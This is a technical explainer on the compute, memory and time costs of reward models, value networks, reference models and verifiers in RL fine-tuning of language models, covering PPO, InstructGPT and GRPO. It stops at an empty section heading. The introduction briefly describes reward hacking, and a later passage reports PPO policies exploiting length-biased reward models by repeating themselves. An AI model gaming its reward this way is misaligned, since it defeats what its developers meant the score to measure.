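# Compute costs of reward models, value networks and verifiers in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

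## One step of training and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers first used this kind of fine-tuning widely to make chat assistants follow instructions. They now also use it to teach models to solve mathematical problems, write software and carry out long tasks with tools.

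The scores come from a neural network trained on human judgements, a program that checks answers, or another language model instructed to grade. Some methods add a network that predicts the score of an attempt before the attempt is over. These components differ enormously in how much compute they need, which affects safety as well as budgets. A developer who wants a model to be honest, or to refuse dangerous requests, usually has to build that aim into the scoring, so the compute a scorer needs helps determine how much oversight is practical in a training run. Economising on scoring also risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

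### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. A rollout can be a single answer or a long series of tool calls. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reduces the many published methods to a repeating loop of generation, assessment and training.

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates one or more rollouts, one token at a time, with each token depending on all the tokens before it. The scorer then gives every rollout a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. A reward of 1 gives little reason to update the policy on a problem it always solves, so the training software converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better a rollout or token did than expected. If the policy averages 0.4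 on a problem, a correct answer worth 1 has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong answer worth 0 has an advantage of −0.4. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a value network to estimate the expected reward, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same prompt.

The last stage is the update, which makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, the update compares the probability the policy now gives each token with the probability it gave when it generated that token. Training systems commonly compute the older log-probabilities by running the policy once more over the finished rollouts, because the fast generation software and the software that computes gradients give slightly different values. After the update, the system copies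 the new weights to the generation software and the next step begins.

The computing resources a component needs depend mostly on whether training changes its weights and whether it reads finished text or writes new text. A frozen network needs little more than its weights in memory, while training a network requires storing several more numbers for each weight. Reading is faster than writing because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel in one forward pass, but needs a new pass for each token it writes.

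| Component | What it does | Weights | How it handles text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Produces the rollouts | Trained | Writes token by token, then rereads the finished rollouts in single passes |
| Reward model | Outputs a reward, having learned from preference or correctness labels | Frozen | Reads a rollout in one pass |
| Process reward model | Scores the intermediate steps of a solution | Usually frozen | Reads, in one pass or several |
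| Value network (critic) | Predicts, from an unfinished rollout, the reward it will end with | Trained | Reads in one pass, with a prediction at every token |
| Reference model | Supplies a baseline for penalising drift | Frozen | Reads in one pass |
| Language-model judge | Grades rollouts according to a prompt | Usually frozen | Reads the rollout, then writes a verdict and often its reasoning |
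| Programmatic verifier | Computes the reward with an answer matcher, a test suite or a proof checker | None | Runs as an ordinary program, sometimes in a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) |

Besta and colleagues explain that the reward model stays frozen so that the target doesn't change during training. The value network has to keep learning because the expected rewards change as the policy does. The reference model is an earlier copy of the policy. Training software compares its log-probabilities with the policy's and penalizes divergence between them, which discourages the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

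### Arithmetic

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how the training objective changes with the weights and with the activations (the intermediate values inside the network). Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, and the two passes together take about 6.

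P is the number of parameters in the policy, and T is the number of response tokens in a batch. Their product, PT, is a convenient unit for counting operations. For a policy with 8 billion parameters and a batch of 1,024 responses of 4,000 tokens each, T is about 4.1 million and PT is about 3.3 × 10¹⁶. Generating the responses takes 2PT operations, recomputing their log-probabilities takes another 2PT, and the update takes 6PT. The base total for the step is therefore 10PT, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations in this example, excluding the scoring of responses.

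*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) uses this breakdown. Other papers also reach 10PT but count different passes, so comparing their totals can be misleading. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts generation, a forward pass of the reference model and the update, with no separate pass for log-probabilities. Without a reference model, its total drops to 8PT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) also counts 10PT with a reference model, and explains that this is correct if each batch is used for only one update, because the update's own forward pass then yields the old log-probabilities. A separate pass would bring its total to 12PT. *sGPO* (2026) itemises 10PT but uses 12PT as a conservative upper bound. In the 8-billion-parameter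 example, which includes the separate pass, a frozen reference model the same size as the policy adds 2PT and brings the total to 12PT.

The example ignores prompt tokens and the compute used by attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. Short prompts matter little. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts only response tokens for generation but counts both prompt and response tokens for the update. Its totals for a 4-billion-parameter model under GRPO (0.349 × 10¹⁸ operations for generation and 1.072 × 10¹⁸ for the update) imply that prompts added only about 2% to the token count. Leaving out prompts would matter more for an agent that reads long files.

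The compute for attention grows with context length. It adds roughly 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token to a forward pass, according to the formula of Besta and colleagues. For a model with 36 layers and a width of 4,096, a typical shape at 8 billion parameters, this adds 7% to the forward pass at 4,000 tokens and about three quarters at 40,000. 10PT is therefore a fair estimate for the example, but it would badly understate the compute for a long agentic rollout.

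Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. For these models, P is the number of active parameters when counting arithmetic and the total number of parameters when counting memory.

### Memory

Training with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in mixed precision, which means doing most of the work in 16-bit numbers and keeping some quantities in 32-bit. *SlideDP* (2026) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the working weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights, and 8 for two running averages that Adam maintains for every weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) traces the 16-byte convention to the paper on ZeRO, a method of splitting training memory across GPUs. Some authors count 18 bytes because they store the gradients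 in 4 bytes instead of 2.

The customary figure is still 16 bytes per parameter, but engineers can reduce it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing Adam's averages in half the space, which saves 4 bytes per parameter. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts the total from 16 bytes to 7 while preserving model quality.

At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter policy needs 128 GB of model state. This doesn't fit on one 80 GB GPU, so the software has to split it across several. A frozen model of the same size needs 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB.

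| Part of the example | Arithmetic | Operations | Model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2PT | 0.66 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Log-probabilities | 2PT | 0.66 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Update | 6PT | 1.97 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Base | 10PT | 3.28 × 10¹⁷ | 128 GB |
| Base with a frozen reference model | 12PT | 3.93 × 10¹⁷ | 144 GB |

The reference model adds 20% to the arithmetic and 12.5% to the model state. It never needs gradients, so an operator can compress it or move it to cheaper hardware. The memory column omits the activations that the backward pass requires and the cache of intermediate results that generation keeps for earlier tokens. Both grow with the number and length of the responses and can be large for long rollouts.

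### Why equal arithmetic takes unequal time

Generation and the log-probability pass each require 2PT of arithmetic, but generation takes much longer. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed the average step for an 8-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs. Of the 185.3 seconds per step, generation took 133.6, log-probabilities 17.9 and the update 31.4. Generation therefore took more than seven times as long as the log-probability pass, and more than four times as long as the update, which requires three times as much arithmetic as generation.

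Memory bandwidth explains most of this. To write one token, a GPU has to read all of the policy's weights from memory, and it has to finish that token before starting the next. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) approximates the time for such an operation as the larger of two quantities: bytes moved divided by memory bandwidth, and operations performed divided by computing speed.

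Suppose, in round numbers, that a GPU can read 4 trillion bytes and perform 400 trillion operations per second. Reading the 16 GB of weights takes 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.04 milliseconds. Generating a 4,000-token response, with one read of the weights per token, therefore takes at least 16 seconds, although the same GPU could process the finished response in a single pass in 0.16 seconds. Batching lets one read of the weights serve many responses, and at around 100 simultaneous responses the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. But a larger batch does not shorten the 16 seconds that any one response needs on that GPU.

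Batches also shrink during generation because short responses finish early, and the GPUs then run at low efficiency on the few that remain. In the synchronous runs of *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), only one response was unfinished for 46% to 82% of generation time. Generation took 64% to 82% of each step in those runs, nearly 70% in measurements by Kim and colleagues, and up to 83% on reasoning tasks in *Laminar* (2025). *TAILROLL* (2026) reports a lower share, 50% to 55%.

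Like the log-probability pass, a reward model that reads finished rollouts takes less time than its arithmetic suggests. A judge that writes out its reasoning has the same limits as the policy, so it can be slow even if it is small.

### Resources outside the training cluster

A run can also use resources that arithmetic, memory and elapsed time don't measure, such as CPUs that execute tests or paid API calls to another company's model. These four quantities must be counted separately, because a component that adds little to one can dominate another.

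Latif and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge through Anthropic's API. Their GRPO run lasted 300 steps and took 5.7 hours on eight GPUs. It used about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, only a third more than a single step of the 8-billion-parameter example. That total excludes the judge, and no figure for the API bill is available. There were more judge calls than the 19,200 rollouts, because a response to a harmful request needed one call for its answer and another for its visible reasoning. The run may well have cost more than its low operation count suggests.

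Using an outside API can move computation out of a developer's GPU-hour count. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (May 2026) needed written grading criteria for 1,865 prompts. GPT-5 produced them through an API in about ten minutes, with no local GPUs. An open-weight model doing the same job locally used 16 GPUs for about six hours, or about 96 GPU-hours. The GPT-5 calls also required computation on OpenAI's servers, but the developer's accounts include only their price.

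### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, each stage starts only after the previous one ends, so a slow scorer lengthens the whole step. *DORA* (2026) describes a strict barrier that prevents a new step from starting until every rollout of the last one is complete. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports an average step of 313 seconds when simple rules computed the rewards. With a language-model judge that started only after generation had ended, the average step took 563 seconds, including 247 seconds of judging.

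Much of that wait can be avoided while keeping the barrier, because the judge can start scoring short rollouts while the policy is still generating long ones. Overlapping the two cut the step to 449 seconds, and a faster judge cut it further to 337, only 8% above the rule-based run. But in the main experiments the judges ran on 16 GPUs of their own, as many as the training used, so a small increase in elapsed time can come with a large increase in hardware.

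Overlap can also slow training. *StageBreaker* (2026), which studies video-generation models, found a slowdown of 20% to 29% when scoring ran on separate GPUs during generation. The total number of GPUs was fixed, the update still had to wait for the whole batch of scores, and the GPUs set aside for scoring were busy for only 36% of each step.

In asynchronous training, one group of GPUs generates rollouts continuously, without waiting for policy updates, while another group updates the policy from whatever scored rollouts are ready. Some rollouts come from an older version of the policy, so the system sets a limit, K, on how many versions old they may be. When Iso and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter policy this way, with a lag of one version, the time per step fell from 185.3 seconds to 75.0, but they used twice as many nodes, 12 for generation and 4 for training. If the batch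 size was the same, total node time per step fell by only about a fifth.

A slow scorer need not delay such a run if there are enough copies of it. Suppose the example's 1,024 responses must be scored every 75 seconds, or about 14 per second. If scoring one response takes a minute, roughly 820 evaluations have to be in progress at any moment. With that capacity, the rewards arrive a minute later, and the training GPUs work on other rollouts in the meantime. With less capacity, the queue grows and scoring limits the speed of the run.

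The delay makes rollouts staler, and in this example a minute of scoring makes each one almost one version older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a rollout is being written from the lag while it waits to be used, and finds that allowing more lag slows early learning. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. In *RLAX* (2025), raising the staleness limit from 16 versions to 32 cut the average step from 75 seconds to 45, with similar gains in reward per step. Asynchronous training also needs at least another 16 GB of memory in the example, because the generating GPUs need a stable copy of the policy while the training GPUs change theirs.

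### Reinforcement learning against pretraining

A few per cent of overhead in reinforcement learning used to matter little, because the whole stage used little compute compared with pretraining. The December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the two stages in GPU-hours for three models.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
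| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

If a scorer had added 10% to the GPU-hours of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, the increase would have equaled 0.5% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. For Beam, a 10% increase would be about 700,000 GPU-hours, or at least 17% of pretraining. That is five times the GPU-hours of DeepSeek-R1's entire reinforcement learning, and on newer hardware. Three models are a small sample, and the Inkling ratio depends on Lambert's guess at an unpublished GPU count. A chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, shows a similar trend. Between early 2024 and late 2026,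 pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

As Lambert points out, GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic because so much of the time goes to sampling. In the synchronous step that Iso and colleagues timed, generation took 72% of the time but accounts for 20% of the operations by the 10PT count. Beam's ratio could therefore be well below 1.7 if measured in operations, although Reflection still had to run the GPUs for those hours.

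## InstructGPT: a reward model and a value network beside the policy

In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to follow instructions. InstructGPT established the layout of four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value network) that many later systems copied or tried to make smaller.

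*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. Contractors then ranked answers from the resulting models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the policy to score well with the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

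### Training the reward model on comparisons

The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI replaced its output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a layer that gives a single number. A contractor saw between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

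loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's output and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the model is in effect predicting a 73% chance that a person would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. Only differences matter, so OpenAI was free to shift all the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

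When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several comparisons. Putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch fixed this. It also saved compute, because the model had to process each answer only once, so nine answers needed only nine forward passes for all 36 comparisons.

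Training the reward model took very little compute. It used one pass over 33,207 prompts. Even if every prompt had nine answers and every answer filled the 2,048-token context, the total would be about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.26 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement-learning stage of the largest model.

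### How PPO uses the value network

The reward model gives one score for a whole answer. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarization and took this score from the end-of-text token. At other tokens, their reward model's output was almost always negative and meant little. PPO needs an advantage for every token, so it also needs a value network, whose outputs are meaningful partway through an answer.

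In InstructGPT this value network started as a copy of the reward model and then kept training. Its predictions enter the advantages through a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For each token t, the training software first computes how much the outlook changed:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the value network's prediction before the token, V(sₜ₊₁) is its prediction afterwards, and rₜ is any reward given at that token. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards; InstructGPT set it to 1, which means no discount. The advantage adds up the present change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

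Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose an answer has three tokens, the value network's predictions before them are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and the final reward is 1. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are 0, 0.3 and 0.3. With λ = 0 these are also the advantages, so the first token gets no credit. With λ = 1 the advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the final reward minus each prediction. This estimate is unbiased even if the value network is inaccurate, but it is noisy because each token's advantage depends on all the random choices of tokens after it. A low λ reduces the noise but makes the estimate more sensitive to the value network's errors. A common compromise is 0.95, which gives advantages of about 0.56, 0.59 and 0.3 here.

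In InstructGPT, rₜ also includes a penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model, and it includes the reward model's score only at the end of the response.

The policy update uses the clipped objective of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. For each token, training tries to raise

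min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token has become 20% more likely, and there is no further incentive to push. If the advantage is negative, the incentive stops once the token is 20% less likely. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the full correction still applies.

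The value network has its own loss, the squared difference between its prediction at each token and a target computed from the rewards that followed. Each update to the value network takes a forward and a backward pass through it, as a policy update does through the policy.

None of this took much compute when researchers invented it. Schulman and colleagues used policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units in their 2017 robot-control experiments. The value networks in the 2015 paper had somewhat over 10,000 parameters, compared with 6 billion for the one in InstructGPT.

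### What the two networks add to a step

*REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) breaks a PPO step into six model calls. The table gives the arithmetic for each, using the previous section's counting rules. It also includes a separate pass to compute the policy's log-probabilities, which *REAL* avoids by recording them during generation.

| Call | All four models the same size | 175B policy and reference, 6B reward model and value network |
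|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the answers | 2PT | 2PT |
| Reward model scores them | 2PT | 0.07PT |
| Value network makes its predictions | 2PT | 0.07PT |
| Reference model computes log-probabilities | 2PT | 2PT |
| Policy update | 6PT | 6PT |
| Value network update | 6PT | 0.21PT |
| Separate log-probability pass by the policy | 2PT | 2PT |
| Total | 22PT | 12.34PT |

A value network as large as the policy adds 8PT to the 10PT base, because it runs one forward pass to make predictions and then a full update. An equally large reward model adds 2PT. At InstructGPT's sizes the two together add 0.34PT, or about 3% of the base, while the frozen reference model adds 20%.

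These figures assume one pass over each batch, as in InstructGPT, which split each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches and used each minibatch for one update. PPO also allows several passes. With four passes, the policy's update would take 24PT and an equal-sized value network would add 26PT.

OpenAI gave two reasons for using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. The larger reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for a value network, and they would have greatly increased the compute for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies. Disagreement among the contractors who labeled the comparisons may help explain this. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and in a cross-validation test, reward models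 predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data about 70% of the time, which leaves little room for a larger network to do better.

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value network of the same size, for all three policy sizes. With the smallest policy, the reward model and value network accounted for by far the largest share of the computation.

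| Policy | Reward model and value network | Whole step, with reference model | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 46PT | 58PT | 79% |
| 6 billion | 10PT | 22PT | 45% |
| 175 billion | 0.34PT | 12.3PT | 3% |

The 3% figure for the compute used by the reward model and value network therefore applies to only one policy in the family. Their compute relative to the policy's depends on the ratio of model sizes, so it falls as the policy grows if their sizes stay fixed.

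Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model used 4.9 and PPO used 60. The two fine-tuning stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. They saw this as evidence that making a model more helpful took little compute, and argued that more spending on alignment would help OpenAI's customers more than training larger models.

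Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to updates on ordinary pretraining text rather than to reinforcement learning. PPO alone made the models worse at some standard language tasks, so OpenAI mixed in these updates, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout. The 256,000 rollouts therefore came with about 2 million pretraining examples. If each example filled the 2,048-token context, the pretraining updates took about 51 petaflop/s-days. The rollouts had at most about 1,000 response tokens each, so at 12.34PT the reinforcement learning took at most about 6.4 petaflop/s-days, leaving out prompts. On this estimate, running the reward model and running and training the value network took less than 0.2 petaflop/s-days in total. If both had had 175 billion parameters, this would have taken up to 5.2 petaflop/s-days.

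### Four models of equal size

Later open reproductions of RLHF mostly used policies of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The simplest way to get a reward model was to replace the output layer of the supervised fine-tuned policy, as Huang and colleagues did at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient RLHF* that the policy and the reference model start as copies of the supervised model, and the value network starts as a copy of the reward model. They note that the reward model could be smaller, but they kept it the same size as the policy to make their comparisons fair.

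Equal sizes also arose less deliberately. A 7-billion-parameter policy is about as big as InstructGPT's reward model, so anyone who kept a reward model of roughly the original size ended up with four networks of about the same size. Unequal sizes remained in use at larger scales. For example, Mei and colleagues pair a 70-billion-parameter policy with 7-billion-parameter reward and value networks.

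The change makes a big difference to memory. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the model state is as follows.

| Network | Bytes per parameter | Model state |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 128 GB |
| Value network | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB |

That is 2.25 times the 128 GB for the policy alone, and the value network accounts for four fifths of the increase. (Replacing the output layer makes the reward and value networks slightly smaller, by about half a billion parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.) By the same rule, the policy in InstructGPT's largest run needed 2,800 GB, while the reward model and value network together needed only 108 GB.

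Santacroce and colleagues report that PPO uses more than three times as much total memory as supervised fine-tuning. This ratio is higher than 2.25, probably because their total includes activations, which PPO has to store for the backward passes of two networks.

### Ways of cutting the memory

The most effective savings come from not training all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's weight matrices, adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only the thin matrices. Gradients and Adam's running averages are then needed only for those matrices. Santacroce and colleagues applied LoRA to the policy and the value network of a 7-billion-parameter Llama setup and measured memory use on each of eight 80 GB GPUs.

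| Method | Answers per GPU at a time | Model memory | Total memory | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (scaled-up estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 220 GB | |
| PPO with adapters | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 s |
| Shared backbone, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 s |
| Shared backbone, one adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 s |

With adapters, four frozen copies of the 7-billion-parameter weights, at about 13.5 GB each, take up almost all the remaining model memory. Two of the copies are redundant, because switching off the policy's adapter turns it back into the reference model, and switching off the value network's adapter turns it back into the reward model. Removing them saved about 20% of the memory with no loss of performance.

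Santacroce and colleagues used one copy of the backbone weights for the policy, value network, reward model and reference model. They trained one network with two output layers, one for predicting tokens and one for scoring answers, then gave it separate adapters for the policy and the value network. With the adapters off, a single forward pass produces both the reward and the reference log-probabilities, which saves 2PT FLOPs.

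Most of the 65% saving in time came from generation, because the freed memory let each GPU handle four answers at once instead of one, which uses the GPU much more efficiently. The time for the update hardly changed, at 1.59 seconds per answer against 1.52. Adapters save some arithmetic in the backward pass, since the frozen weights need no gradients, but every forward pass still takes as much computation as before.

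Sharing can reduce quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shared backbone with two adapters had an expected win rate of 55.5% against the other methods, compared with 50.7% for ordinary PPO with adapters. With one adapter for both the policy and the value network, the win rate fell to 46.5%, below plain supervised fine-tuning, and training was unstable. On a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model, separate backbones did better than shared ones. Santacroce and colleagues never ran full PPO, because of the resources it needs, so their results can't show how much quality using adapters loses.

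Another option is to move the frozen networks out of GPU memory. Huang and colleagues kept the reference and reward models in CPU memory when they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter policy on eight H100 GPUs. In the 8-billion-parameter example, this would free 32 of the 288 GB. The value network is harder to move because it trains at every step.

Engineers can also change which GPUs hold which network during a step. Many systems spread all four networks across all the GPUs, which wastes time on communication. Others give each network its own GPUs, which then sit idle while other stages finish. Mei and colleagues' system searches for a separate arrangement for each of the six calls and moves the weights between calls. This makes better use of the existing memory and GPUs, and mainly saves time.

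### Where the time goes

Mei and colleagues timed each call on H100 GPUs. The "fixed" columns give the times with one conventional arrangement for every call, and the "reassigned" columns give the times with the arrangements their search found. All times are in seconds.

| Call | 7B policy, 7B value network, fixed | Same, reassigned | 70B policy, 7B value network, fixed | Same, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
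| Generation | 44.2 | 16.3 | 241.8 | 185.1 |
| Reward model | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Value predictions | 6.8 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Reference model | 7.6 | 8.0 | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Policy update | 24.7 | 26.6 | 163.4 | 108.0 |
| Value network update | 24.3 | 28.1 | 35.7 | 20.8 |
| Whole step | 122.6 | 64.0 | 546.8 | 383.1 |

When the models were the same size and used the fixed arrangement, the reward model and value network took 38.4 seconds, or 31% of the step, although they account for half the arithmetic of the six calls. The value network took 31.1 of those seconds. When the policy was ten times their size, the two together took 11% of the step, slightly less than the reference model alone.

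Reassigning GPUs shortened the step by 48% at equal model sizes. Much of this came from updating the policy on one machine while the value network updated on another, at nearly the same speed. The value network's update rose from 24.3 to 28.1 seconds, but it used half as many GPUs and added almost nothing to the length of the step. It still added GPU-hours, because it occupied eight GPUs that could otherwise have helped with the policy.

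Generation took only 25% to 48% of the step in these tests. Mei and colleagues used artificial data and made every answer run to the maximum length, so no GPU waited for a few long answers to finish. Real answers vary a lot in length. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a median of 378 tokens in a million real chatbot conversations, with 5% of answers longer than 1,373 tokens. They report that generation takes more than 68.4% of an RLHF iteration, which is within the range of the measurements in the previous section.

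Wang and colleagues also found that a GPU generates fewer tokens per second when only a few long answers are left to finish. One generation worker with 24 unfinished answers produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another with a single answer left produced 103. Moving five answers from the first worker to the second raised their combined output by 40%.

Based on these measurements, the reward model and value network together take roughly 17% of the step time in a realistic run with four models of equal size. This assumes that generation takes 68% of the step and that the rest divides as it did in Mei and colleagues' fixed arrangement. The share is low because neither network generates text. The 2026 experiments discussed below time the value network directly.

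### The cost of the labels

These figures exclude the work of the people who ranked the answers. OpenAI hired, screened and trained about 40 contractors, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors read and ranked between about 130,000 and 300,000 answers for the reward model's training prompts alone, and also wrote most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and compute together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give a separate cost for the labels.

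The cost of labelling, unlike the compute needed to run a reward model, doesn't grow with the size of the policy or the number of rollouts, and OpenAI could use one set of rankings for all three policies. But if developers want the reward model to keep up with a changing policy, they have to pay for new rankings of that policy's answers. Most of the comparisons in InstructGPT used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from policies trained with PPO.

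A reward model that takes little compute to run can also give a poor training signal. Santacroce and colleagues found that the most upvoted answers in a Stack Exchange question-and-answer dataset tended to be longer, which led to trivial reward models, and that policies trained with PPO often learned to repeat themselves. Using more compute for the same reward model would not have corrected this.

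OpenAI instructed its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. A reward model trained with the reversed priorities would have needed the same compute per rollout. Replacing the contractors with an AI model makes labels much cheaper but, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, does not change the computation of the policy and value network.

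## DeepSeek-R1: training without a value network

In the 8-billion-parameter example with four equal networks, the value network accounts for 8PT of the 22PT of arithmetic and 128 of the 288 GB of model state. It provides a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. In February 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed estimating this baseline by sampling instead. Their method, GRPO, became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with GRPO to reason at length before answering.

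### A baseline from the group

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, gave two reasons for dropping the value network. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because the reward model typically scores only the last token while the value network has to be accurate at every token. With GRPO, the policy generates a group of G rollouts for each prompt. The advantage of rollout i is

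Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is the list of the group's rewards and std is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, which add up to zero over the eight attempts, apart from rounding.

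Rare outcomes get large advantages. *sGPO* gives the advantage of each success as √((G − n)/n), where G is the group size and n is the number of successes. In a group of eight, a single success gets 2.65, while seven successes get 0.38 each. But a group has the most total influence when it splits evenly between successes and failures, because the absolute values of its advantages add up to 8 with four successes and 5.3 with one.

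GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to every token, using the rollout's advantage. It also moves the penalty for drifting from the reference model out of the reward and into the loss. For each token, the penalty is proportional to q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This expression is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 when the policy's is twice the reference model's. GRPO still has to run the reference model on every rollout.

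Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 rollouts per question and 1,024 per batch. The model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. They removed only the value network and still used a learned reward model, which they had built from their own 7-billion-parameter base model.

Sampling responses in groups doesn't have to increase the number of rollouts. The 1,024 responses in the 8-billion-parameter example could come from 1,024 prompts under PPO or from 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each under GRPO. Generation takes 2PT FLOPs either way, but each GRPO step covers fewer different prompts.

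### Does GRPO halve the cost of PPO?

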